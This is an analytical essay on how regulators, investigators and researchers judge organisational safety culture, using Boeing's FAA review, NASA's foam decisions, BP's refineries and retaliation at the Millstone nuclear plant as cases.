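After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law in 2020 that reformed how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft (Koenig, 2024). The law also ordered an outside study of Boeing. The FAA lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees do work such as approving designs and inspecting aircraft on its behalf. Congress wanted to know whether Boeing's safety processes fostered a safety culture, whether its efforts to instil "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" were effective, and whether it could make sound decisions in this delegated work.

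The FAA selected the panel, which first met in March 2023. Its report, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. One team read documents, including more than 4,000 pages from Boeing that contained over 100 policies and procedures. Another analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. Over 11 weeks, the panel also conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each at least an hour long. The Boeing interviews took place at six sites or online, with employees ranging from line workers to senior executives, and a board member. The panel reported no structured observation of work like the NRC's.

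It concluded that there was a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and the rest of the organisation. This appears in the panel's summary rather than among the numbered findings, so readers have to assemble the support for it from the rest of the report:

| Subject | Policies and senior management | Interviews, surveys and records |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The chairman told shareholders that "safety remains paramount" | Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022 |
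| Reporting | Boeing preferred employees to use its Speak Up system | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| Delegated engineers | A reorganisation gave them new supervisors, separate from the business units | Some had little or no contact with the new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
| Training | Every employee had to take training in safety management | Boeing counted who had completed it and did not measure what they had learnt |

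The evidence on reporting and supervision is the most persuasive, because employees were describing what they did. The panel also found that many of them knew little about the company's safety culture programme or about terms such as "just culture", meaning fair treatment of people who make mistakes. This finding is weaker evidence, because a mechanic can be careful without knowing the terms, and some employees could describe daily activities that fitted the idea.

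The panel wrote that "many" employees or "a majority" held a view, but gave no figures. With more than 250 interviews, it could have reported how many people distrusted Speak Up. That would have helped readers judge how wide the disconnect was and whether it was worse at some sites.

The panel also placed the burden of proof on Boeing. When the company supplied no measures of whether its changes to the delegated work had succeeded, panel members concluded that it was not monitoring the changes. This inference was reasonable because a company with good figures would have had good reason to produce them. But the panel also knew of serious quality problems that became public while it was working, including the door panel that blew out in January 2024 and led the FAA to limit Boeing's production. The panel acknowledges that such problems "amplified" its concerns. That September, the FAA's *Review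 Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 recommendations, although the FAA did not repeat the interviews.

### Programmes on paper and in practice

US prosecutors face a similar problem when a company under investigation asks for credit for its compliance programme, the system meant to stop its staff breaking the law. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. A company can answer the first question with good documents, but to answer the other two, prosecutors need to know what the company spent, whom it gave authority to and what the results were.

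Boeing's safety management system would have been rated highest for its design. The FAA panel found that its procedures reflected international and American frameworks, though their complexity and constant revision confused employees. Boeing had enough resources, in facilities and current staff, but experienced people were leaving. Most of the problems were in how the system worked in practice, so an assessor who read only the procedures would have missed them.

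Improvements that begin only during settlement talks reveal less about a company's priorities than earlier ones do. According to Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy, Marnee Rand of the Justice Department told a conference in March 2026 that companies should start improving their programmes as soon as the facts emerge, and not wait for the talks.

The 2024 guidance covers companies in general. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", the department's term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026).

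### Coached interviewees and staged behaviour

Some Boeing employees told the FAA panel that the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel did not report what the lawyers said, and the purpose may have been innocent, such as explaining confidentiality. Some panel members felt that employees were treating the interviews as an audit. If the briefing made employees more guarded, readers should give less weight to any praise of Boeing and more to the criticism.

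Organisations can put a lot of work into preparing for inspectors. The consultancy ScottMadden (2013) describes helping the power company PSEG prepare a nuclear station for a 95002 inspection, the level below 95003. The work included "key messages and focused communications" for the site. The inspectors resolved the original issue, found nothing further, and called the safety culture a strength, noting the participation and energy in their focus groups. ScottMadden estimates that the station thereby avoided a 95003 inspection that would have cost $100–200 million to prepare for.

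This account comes from a consultancy advertising its services, and the station may well have improved. But with so much money at stake, a company that cared only about the result would also have paid for the preparation, so energetic focus groups after such a campaign are weak evidence of a real safety culture.

The NRC acknowledges that people may work differently and avoid sensitive topics while they are being observed. Repeated observation helps a little, since a crew may find it tiring to keep up an act for a week. Older records help more, because an operator can rehearse a meeting but would have to falsify documents to change last year's overtime or the reasons it gave for postponing a repair. Inspectors can also interview people separately about the same incident and compare their accounts.

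These methods do not work well for detecting the underlying assumptions in Schein's model, which may leave no trace in meeting minutes. Whether an assessor notices them depends on the assessor's experience.

### Inspectors who judge differently

Svensson (2010), in *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*, interviewed 13 inspectors at a European civil aviation authority. The inspectors had no standard way of assessing safety culture and did not inspect it as a separate item. They used the concept to explore informal and social influences on safety, particularly how closely what people did matched the formal account of their work.

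Two such inspectors could visit the same airline, pursue different leads and form different opinions. Svensson's study can't show how often this happens, because it relied on interviews about the inspectors' methods and did not compare their verdicts on one organisation. Inspectors' freedom to choose their own leads also has advantages, since an inspector with a fixed checklist may miss a problem that its writers did not anticipate.

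The NRC tries to limit differences between its assessors while leaving room for judgement. Before they start counting, the assessors watch several activities together, compare their checklists and settle any disagreement about what an item means. The NRC also has two assessors lead separate focus groups from the same department. Assessors need a formal qualification, and they must have taken part in such an inspection before they can qualify to lead one.

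These measures should make assessors more consistent, but they can still share a mistake. If their training taught them all to treat a lively meeting as a sign of a healthy culture, they would all rate a well-rehearsed one as healthy. To find out whether their judgements are accurate, a regulator would have to compare them with how plants later performed, as researchers have done with surveys.

### Assessors whom the operator pays

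The NRC first examines the third-party assessment, which is done by a firm that the operator has hired. The firm may want more work from the same client, and an assessor known for harsh reports may find few clients. In Britain, ONR expects the operator to specify the independent assessment, supervise it and review the result without unduly influencing it, which may be difficult with so much contact between them.

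ONR's main safeguard is that the assessors should be "culturally distinct" from the organisation, because insiders share its assumptions and have trouble seeing them. This is less effective against financial pressure, since an outside consultant who depends on the client's fees may see a problem and still describe it gently. ONR also accepts teams from other nuclear operators, who do the work in exchange for the same service, and missions from the IAEA. Neither depends on the client's fees in the same way, though operators that assess each other have a reason to be lenient.

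A better response is for the regulator to repeat part of the consultants' work. If NRC staff interview a random sample and hear much more serious complaints than the consultants reported, both the consultants and the operator that accepted their report lose credibility. The possibility of such a check gives both a reason to be frank, provided the regulator checks often enough.

The Justice Department has traditionally also been able to require an outside monitor, whom the company pays but who reports to the government. It is now using monitors less. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the department will no longer require one for a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully. Reporting an offence that prosecutors might never have discovered is some evidence of good faith, but it does not show whether the company's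 new programme will still be working two years later.

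## What accident investigations infer from past decisions

After an accident, investigators can examine years of decisions that an organisation made before it needed to impress anyone. Its managers may have put off repairs, waived their own rules, cut budgets, tied bonuses to output or ignored earlier recommendations. They had to weigh safety against money or time in each case, so the decisions are good evidence of the priorities they acted on. The main weakness of this method is that investigators already know about the accident and rarely search as thoroughly in organisations that have not had one.

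### Judging decisions instead of measuring culture

*Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) argues against trying to measure culture after an accident. Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, says that a questionnaire would mostly measure the attitudes of people shaken by the accident, and that living among employees to observe them takes far longer than an investigation can last. One researcher he cites spent two years working at a grain company. Even proof that managers cared little about safety would not show that this caused the accident, since other safeguards might have made up for it.

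He proposes that investigators examine the company's decisions in four steps:

1. Identify factors in the accident that they can check, such as a missed repair.
2. Decide whether these were errors by the organisation. Several people must have been acting in their official roles, under conditions that the organisation created.
3. Ask whether the accident would have happened without the errors.
4. Decide whether the organisation is responsible, because its managers acted against information they had, ignored an obvious danger or failed to act when they should have.

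Strauch's main example is a June 2009 collision on the Washington subway, in which a train under automatic control hit a stationary one, killing its operator and eight passengers. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train. About five years earlier, a similar fault had almost caused a collision, and the transit authority had begun a slow upgrade programme. Technicians replaced components at the accident site two months before the crash and worked on the circuit again six days before it. The circuit was still unreliable when tested after each repair, but managers let trains continue at normal speed.

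The authority clearly fails the fourth step, because its managers knew about the fault and could have slowed the trains on that stretch. Strauch thinks the finding described the authority's safety culture better than a direct assessment would have. The finding is more specific, but it covers only the part of the organisation that dealt with signals.

Good decisions at head office can also give a misleading picture of a company's safety culture. Strauch describes a shipping company that exceeded legal requirements in several ways and did well in audits. After one of its vessels struck a highway bridge, investigators found that practices on board were much worse than the company believed. Someone who had examined only the company's decisions would probably have trusted it.

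Investigators also need to check the records they use. In *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture*, French and Steel (2017) draw on experience at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. They warn that maintenance records are often incomplete, that a job recorded as finished may not have been done, and that minutes cover only some of what managers discuss. They also distrust evaluations carried out after an accident, because people may already have changed how they work. Audits from before the accident avoid that problem, though a weak audit system may itself have contributed to the accident.

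### NASA's decisions about foam

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines why NASA had kept flying with a problem it had known about for more than twenty years.

The shuttle's design requirements essentially ruled out falling debris. Yet on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so much of the heat shield that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Cameras later recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available pictures. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The board found six losses there before Columbia's last flight:

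| Launch | Foam missing from the ramp area | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the case, with no record of correcting the cause |
| January 1990 | Part of a gap 28 inches across | Made small holes to let trapped gas escape |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, and another did not consider it a safety issue |
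| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice the loss until after the 2003 accident |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice the loss until after the 2003 accident |
| October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Postponed the answer until after two more flights |

The last decision is the most revealing. NASA had classed every earlier ramp loss it knew of as an "in-flight anomaly", which required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002, a group that reviewed launch photographs recommended the same classification for the latest loss. Managers instead asked for a report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight in January. They were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

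The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares Columbia with Challenger.

Safe landings were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. If each loss of foam from the ramp had a one in ten chance of destroying a shuttle, there would still have been a 66% chance that none of the four losses NASA knew about would destroy one. Yet managers treated the successful flights as data that justified further ones.

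NASA was capable of putting safety ahead of its schedule, but it was bad at deciding which problems were dangerous. When engineers found damaged wiring, and later cracks in parts of the propellant lines, it stopped launches, sometimes for months. Because these delays set back its schedule, they were evidence that it took those dangers seriously. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA spent time and money on problems it had classed as serious, but treated foam as routine maintenance.

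### What remained of the changes after Challenger

The board compared this history with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a booster rocket. NASA had known for years that the seals were eroding, which the design did not allow, and had repeatedly accepted the risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster wanted a delay because of the cold. In 2003, engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Both times, managers effectively asked the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally expected proof that it was safe.

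How an organisation handled earlier recommendations is useful evidence because outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did once attention had moved elsewhere. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission under William Rogers told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes, did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

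NASA made many of the other changes the commission wanted, but later management decisions undid them. In the decade before Columbia's loss, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA cut its safety staff and relied more on contractors, and the board found one person holding at least three safety posts. An inspector who visited soon after the reforms could have seen real improvements and wrongly expected them to last through the 1990s.

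The board had this history in mind when it made 29 recommendations, 15 of them conditions for flying again. Warwick reported that the board had "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. In criticism that SpaceRef published, reviewers of NASA's return to flight thought the agency had again let a launch date drive its decisions. They wanted NASA to study the physics of foam loss, and alternatives such as a stronger orbiter, before choosing a date.

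The comparison calls for caution. Vaughan had already explained Challenger through the normalisation of deviance, so she may have been quicker to see similarities than differences. The accidents did differ, and the board pointed out some of the differences. Engineers had left a record of growing concern about the O-rings, but the board found no such record about foam. Comparing the two failures also cannot show how NASA handled other hazards during the 87 missions between them. The evidence about the safety office is stronger, because it does not depend on how similar the accidents were.

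### BP's refineries before and after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while starting up a unit. Liquid flowed into a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal investigator, traced the accident partly to decisions by BP and by Amoco, the refinery's owner until 1999. Several of them followed explicit warnings:

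| Year | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | After two serious incidents, the refinery planned a review of the venting system | Nobody completed the review |
| 2002 | A BP study found a potential for a major accident, and another report blamed a decade of maintenance cuts | Improvements focused largely on personal safety, such as preventing falls |
| 2003 | A hazard review recommended a second control-room operator during start-ups | BP did not add one, and gave the only operator a third unit to run |
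| 2004 | An audit found that many relief valves had no design calculations | By 2005, a legally required study of the tower's relief system was 13 years overdue |
| 2004 | Three major accidents, two of which killed three people in total | That year, BP executives asked refineries to cut their budgets by another 25% |

In 1999, BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries. Texas City then reduced the number of control-room operators in that area from two to one. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". BP therefore had the information that Strauch's fourth step requires.

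A 2004 survey also gave a good warning in this case. Workers reported an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents and believed that the refinery rewarded production and keeping to budget above all else. An outsider who saw only the budget might have worried less, because maintenance spending rose that year. But the investigators found that most of the increase went on environmental requirements and on repairs after accidents and breakdowns, and too little went on preventing them.

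BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, after the Chemical Safety Board urged it to. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, examined process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, using interviews, documents, technical reviews and a survey. It did not look for the cause of the explosion.

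BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people", but the panel found overdue equipment inspections and the same faults in one audit after another. At the Whiting refinery in Indiana, consultants found pressure trapped between relief valves and the thin disks beneath them, which are meant to burst when the pressure gets too high. Operators had recorded the problem in seven of eight places every quarter for two years. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants raised it, so it had persisted because no one acted on the refinery's own logs.

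In the survey, 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) responded to 65 statements about process safety. The panel thought a statement deserved attention if about 20% or more of the answers were negative, because even a minority view could point to a catastrophic risk. But the questionnaire was new, so the panel could not tell whether BP's workers were more worried than those at other companies or whether things were improving.

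Drawing on all its evidence, the Baker Panel report found a very open and trusting atmosphere at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Even so, it found serious weaknesses at all five refineries it reviewed, including Cherry Point.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had left Texas City vulnerable to a catastrophe, while the Baker panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety. Both can be right, because executives can order the same percentage cut everywhere without targeting any safety project. The Chemical Safety Board also found that BP's executives had not assessed how their cuts would affect safety, which is evidence that they gave it little weight.

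### Why a low injury rate misled BP

Before the explosion, BP judged process safety at its US refineries mainly by injury rates. These had improved considerably, and the Baker panel found that they gave the company false confidence. Most injuries come from accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. Better footwear and careful driving prevent many of these, but they don't fix a corroded pipe or a broken level gauge.

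Suppose a refinery halves its injuries from 40 a year to 20. Meanwhile, neglected maintenance raises the chance of a major explosion from one in 200 a year to one in 40. The refinery has become five times as likely to explode, but in 39 years out of 40 its managers will see only the better injury figures. (These numbers are invented.)

BP did have better information. The panel found that the company tracked some measures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Reports to senior managers combined the refineries' figures, so the total could hide a bad result at one of them. According to the Chemical Safety Board, 23 workers had died at Texas City in the thirty years before the explosion.

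The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. The panel acknowledged that BP was not unusual in relying on injury rates. A low rate is some evidence that a company can prevent common injuries, but outsiders should not use it to judge the risk of explosions.

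### Whether Deepwater Horizon shows that BP had not recovered

By the time the panel reported, BP had promised more money and staff for process safety. The panel thought it was too early to tell whether the improvements would last. It recommended an independent monitor for at least five years and wanted BP to become an industry leader in process safety.

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group, made up of outside experts, concluded that BP still had a culture of risk-taking and cost-cutting, as it had at Texas City and before a 2006 oil spill in Alaska.

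The blowout is limited evidence about the refineries, because BP drilled the well through a different part of the company, on a contractor's rig, and the panel had reviewed only refineries. The Study Group also traced the disaster to the wider offshore industry and its regulators, and accepted that there might be no clear evidence of anyone consciously putting cost before safety. Careful companies can have accidents too. Suppose a company like BP had a 2% chance of such a blowout over three years if its recovery was real, and a 6% chance if it was not. After a blowout, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a real recovery from 50% to 25%, which is a large change but not a conclusive one.

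The blowout is stronger evidence against the claim that BP as a whole had learnt from Texas City. After three serious incidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, company officials wrote that cost reductions had unofficially come before safety, yet BP did not act effectively on those findings at Texas City. Since BP had failed to apply lessons from one refinery at another, there was little reason to expect it to pass them on to a drilling team.

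Follow-up inspections are better evidence about BP's refineries than the offshore blowout is. In October 2009, six months before the blowout, OSHA proposed a record $87 million fine for Texas City, largely because it found that BP had not corrected hazards it had agreed to correct after the explosion there. BP contested the findings. If OSHA was right, the recovery was already failing at the refinery where BP had the most reason to make it work.

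### Evidence that nobody produced for an assessor

Accident investigators can often demand internal papers, but most outsiders cannot, so researchers have looked for signs of culture that they can collect without questioning employees. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 articles that used 135 such measures, from 16 kinds of source. Some articles analysed the language of emails, annual reports or online reviews by staff. Others looked at practices, such as company policies and executives' rewards.

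Reader and colleagues judged that 48% of the measures had good or promising validity, meaning evidence that they measure the aspect of culture they are meant to. Many of these were based on language, and measures of practices were less well established. Accident investigations rely heavily on practices, such as bonus plans, but researchers have done less to establish what these indicate about an organisation's values.

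The sources also differ in how candid they are. A company writes its annual report for investors, so it has a strong incentive to make a good impression. Employees write emails to get their work done, but outsiders seldom see them. Complaints to a regulator are often easier to count, and in Morrow and colleagues' nuclear study, plants with low survey scores tended to have more of them.

Reader and Gillespie (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Organisational Behaviour in Corporate Scandals*, analysed about 3.8 million words of online reviews by employees of 218 European companies. They used software to measure how prominent pressure to meet targets was in each company's reviews, and identified scandals from news articles and Wikipedia. Companies where this pressure was prominent were at greater risk of a scandal. A closer reading of the reviews suggested that this was because leaders rewarded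 misconduct or set targets that people could not meet honestly, colleagues treated bad behaviour as normal, and employees were under strain.

This study did not start from a failure and work backwards, so it avoids one weakness of accident investigations, but it has others. People choose whether to post a review, and those with a grievance may be more likely to do so. Journalists may also cover some companies more closely and so find more of their scandals. The study looked at scandals rather than explosions, so its result may not apply to process safety. *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture* calls this research nascent and treats the measures as a supplement to surveys. For now, a cluster of reviews about impossible targets gives an inspector good reason to visit a company, but is weak evidence for judging its safety culture.

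### Hindsight and the missing comparison

A refinery that exploded may have had no more overdue repairs than other refineries, even though each one looks like a warning once investigators know about the explosion. Suppose that 90% of refineries that suffer a major explosion had an overdue safety study beforehand. If 60% of other refineries also had one, overdue studies are only 1.5 times as common at refineries that explode. If only 10% did, they are nine times as common. Investigators can't tell which is the case by examining a single explosion.

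Investigators also find more problems after a disaster because they look harder. The Chemical Safety Board interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents about the Texas City refinery explosion. Few refineries that have not had a disaster have been examined this closely, and if they were, investigators would surely find embarrassing emails at some of them.

The Columbia investigators nearly made a mistake of this kind. Of the seven known foam losses from the left ramp, including the one in 2003, five had happened on Columbia's flights, which looked like a trend that NASA should have spotted. The investigators then realised that they had suitable pictures from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30. If the losses were spread at random over all 113 shuttle flights, Columbia would have had five or more of the seven about 1% of the time. Counting only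 flights with pictures, the figure is about 5%. That is still unusual, but it is much weaker evidence of negligence than the pattern first appeared to be.

Investigators can reasonably answer the charge of hindsight by judging decisions against rules and information that existed beforehand, as Strauch's fourth step requires. NASA itself had banned debris and set the deadline that it then postponed. The law required the relief study that BP could not produce. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also tried to see each foam strike as engineers had seen it at the time. It rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the earlier O-ring decisions to Russian roulette, because the people involved had not thought they were risking disaster.

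Investigators can argue that their job is to prevent the next accident. A missing relief study is dangerous even if many other refineries also lack one. Strauch is less sure how far investigators should fault a company for missing a danger that few others in its industry had recognised.

This reply is enough for assigning responsibility and deciding what to fix, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust one company more than another. The Baker panel's work partly addresses that question, because the panel also found serious weaknesses at four BP refineries other than Texas City, where the explosion happened. BP may have had a poor process safety culture throughout, or such weaknesses may have been common across the industry. The panel met with other companies but made no findings about them, although it doubted that the problems were limited to BP.

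A fair comparison would match each refinery that had a major accident with several that did not but were similar in age, size and hazards. Researchers would collect the same documents for the same years and remove anything that revealed whether an accident followed. Experts would then rate the decisions, and would need to count those that favoured safety as well as those that did not. Major accidents are so rare that the researchers would probably have to include smaller events, such as large leaks. Companies without an accident would also have little reason to hand over their emails.

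Regulators could require every refinery to report the same few things each year, such as overdue safety studies, waived rules and unfinished recommendations. After an accident, investigators would then know whether the refinery's backlog had been unusual. Regulators could also act on an unusual backlog before an accident happened.

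## What happens to people who raise concerns

An overdue safety study or a waived rule is more likely to become known if the employees who know about it are willing to speak up. Their willingness depends a lot on what happened to the last person who did. How an organisation treats people who raise concerns is therefore evidence of its priorities, and it also affects how much other evidence outsiders will get.

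How an organisation treats people who raise concerns is hard to fake because so many people see it. In a 2003 survey at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 8% of workers said they had suffered harassment, retaliation or discrimination for raising concerns, and 15% knew a co-worker who had. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, 39% of workers in 1997 knew someone who had raised a concern and suffered for it. These figures come from Lochbaum's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017), a critique written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

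These percentages do not measure how many people suffered retaliation, since hundreds of workers can know about the same dismissal. A single dismissal can do so much damage for the same reason. The NRC (1996) warned in a policy statement that workers may keep their concerns to themselves if they merely believe a colleague suffered retaliation. If management then announces an open-door policy, workers will compare it with what they saw.

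Promoting an engineer two years after their concern kept a reactor shut for a week is much better evidence of a real safety culture than thanking a worker who reports a loose handrail. Even an indifferent company will thank the worker, because doing so is easy. The reactor shutdown costs the company a lot of money, and managers who care mainly about output will be tempted to hold it against the engineer.

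### How the US regulator looks for fear

The NRC's glossary entry *Safety Conscious Work Environment* defines the term as a workplace that encourages employees to report safety concerns without fear of criticism or retaliation from their supervisors. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 says a chilling effect occurs when an event, decision or policy change makes people think that someone is discouraging or suppressing safety concerns. If the effect goes beyond an isolated case to several people, a shift or a department, the agency calls it a chilled work environment. People there keep quiet because they expect to be punished or ignored. A manager can cause this unintentionally, for example by dismissing someone for a good reason but at a bad time.

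The NRC's first source is the complaints it receives, which it calls allegations. In 2024 it received 261 about reactors, other licensed facilities and their suppliers. To judge the environment at a particular plant, it counts only those from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources, since these people may have come to the NRC because they did not trust their employer. It looks more closely at plants with an unusual number of these allegations. The Saint Lucie plant in Florida stood out in 2024, and the NRC confirmed that the plant's operations department had a chilled work environment.

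Interviews can show how common fear of retaliation is. According to Lochbaum, nearly 25% of the workers the NRC interviewed at the San Onofre plant in California in 2010 thought management would retaliate against people who took safety concerns to the agency.

When the NRC is worried enough, it sends the company a "chilling effect" letter. The letter is meant to ensure that the company encourages workers to raise concerns and deals with them promptly, according to an NRC statement reposted by Kearney (2016). Wolf Creek in Kansas got one in August 2013. Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant* reports that this was partly because allegations had risen since 2010, including 19 concerns about the work environment. Watts Bar in Tennessee got one in 2016, after control-room operators alleged that managers were basing decisions on the schedule instead of safety.

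The NRC can act without proving illegal retaliation. In 2000, its investigators identified no specific violation at a research reactor in Missouri, but they confirmed that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The agency then asked what the reactor's managers were doing about it.

This evidence depends on employees complaining or answering interviewers frankly. Some employees at Watts Bar said they might hesitate to talk even to the NRC. A plant where everyone felt that way could produce fewer complaints and so look healthier than Watts Bar did.

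### Retaliation at Millstone

By the end of March 1996, all three reactors at Millstone were shut down. Unit 1's crews had often moved used fuel into the storage pool sooner than the licence allowed, and inspectors were finding many other safety problems that employees had apparently been reluctant to report. In December 1995, an NRC group had started to review ten years of employee complaints at the plant, and it reported in September 1996.

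The group that reviewed the Millstone nuclear plant found a workplace that did not tolerate dissent and repeatedly discriminated against people who raised concerns. According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the agency had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, which the group took as a sign that the company's own channels were not working. Employees also believed that the managers responsible for discrimination had not been properly disciplined.

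An NRC file describes an employee who wrote to a manager that a task force was not addressing his concerns, and then took them to the company's concerns programme and the NRC.

The company, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities, already knew about this. Its own reviews since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns instead of rewarding them. An operator deserves some credit for commissioning a frank review of itself, but much less if it gets the same findings for five years and doesn't act on them.

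In October 1996, the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent overseer before it restarted any reactor. The overseer's members had to have no previous direct involvement in the activities they would oversee. They had to send each report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. If an employee brought them a concern, they were to suggest taking it to the company, then to the NRC. If the employee would do neither, they were to forward it to the NRC themselves. The oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied with the company's performance, not just its programmes.

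### What the overseer measured, and why the NRC allowed a restart

The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and another 298 in February 1998, from every department. It asked whether workers would raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to deal with them. It also read case files, watched meetings and investigated alleged retaliation.

From this evidence it rated 12 attributes of a strong safety culture on a colour scale from red, through three shades of yellow, to green. An attribute rated red or the lowest yellow was not acceptable for a restart. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, explains how the overseer grouped these attributes under four criteria that the company had set for itself:

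1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Management evaluates, ranks and resolves them effectively.
3. The employee concerns programme, a separate office outside the normal chain of command, deals with those that remain.
4. Managers find and correct the parts of the plant where people are afraid to speak.

The overseer rated all four acceptable in April 1998. NRC staff had also checked some of the work themselves by reading 18 case files from the concerns programme, attending training and watching a meeting of the board that reviewed disciplinary action. The staff recommended that the commissioners accept this part of the case for restarting Unit 3, and the commissioners authorised the restart that June.

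The company reported that the number of trouble spots had fallen from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998. But it had stopped counting new ones that it caught early, and NRC staff pointed out that the count might no longer be useful.

Managers also made serious mistakes during the recovery. In the summer of 1997, after the overseer had started work, they took action against two contractors in the motor-operated valve department. The company later decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. It then set up an Executive Review Board to check proposed reprimands, suspensions, demotions and dismissals for signs of retaliation before they took effect.

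Callan treats this response as evidence that managers were willing to admit mistakes, which the 1996 review had found them reluctant to do. It is some evidence, but a company with three idle reactors had strong reasons to reverse the decision, whatever it thought of the contractors.

The seven months after the restart are more informative. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) reports that the overseer did much less in that time, while employees kept raising issues inside the company and few went to the NRC. NRC staff still saw "some fragility" in the programmes, and a reorganisation was coming, but they recommended ending the order. Diaz (1999) agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, citing the same seven months. An NRC official told Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2000) that the commissioners had lifted the order on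 the condition that Little Harbor stay on as a consultant.

Little Harbor's contract had banned it from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended, so that it would not write favourable reports to win more business. The company asked to drop the ban, and NRC staff did not object because they thought the overseer had been suitably critical. They may have been right about Little Harbor, but a future overseer that expects the same exception will have less reason to be independent.

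### Why more reports can be good news

In 2020, the NRC received three allegations about Millstone, at or below the industry average, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). Employees may have trusted Dominion Energy, which owned the plant by then, or had few problems to report, or been afraid to report them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* compares two imaginary plants, one with 20 allegations and one with none. Workers at the first may distrust their managers, but workers at the second may have such low standards that they report nothing.

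In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, Amy Edmondson found higher error rates where staff rated their nurse manager more highly. She had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors. For six months, investigators looked for errors in patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and the correlation between a unit's error rate and its manager's coaching was 0.74.

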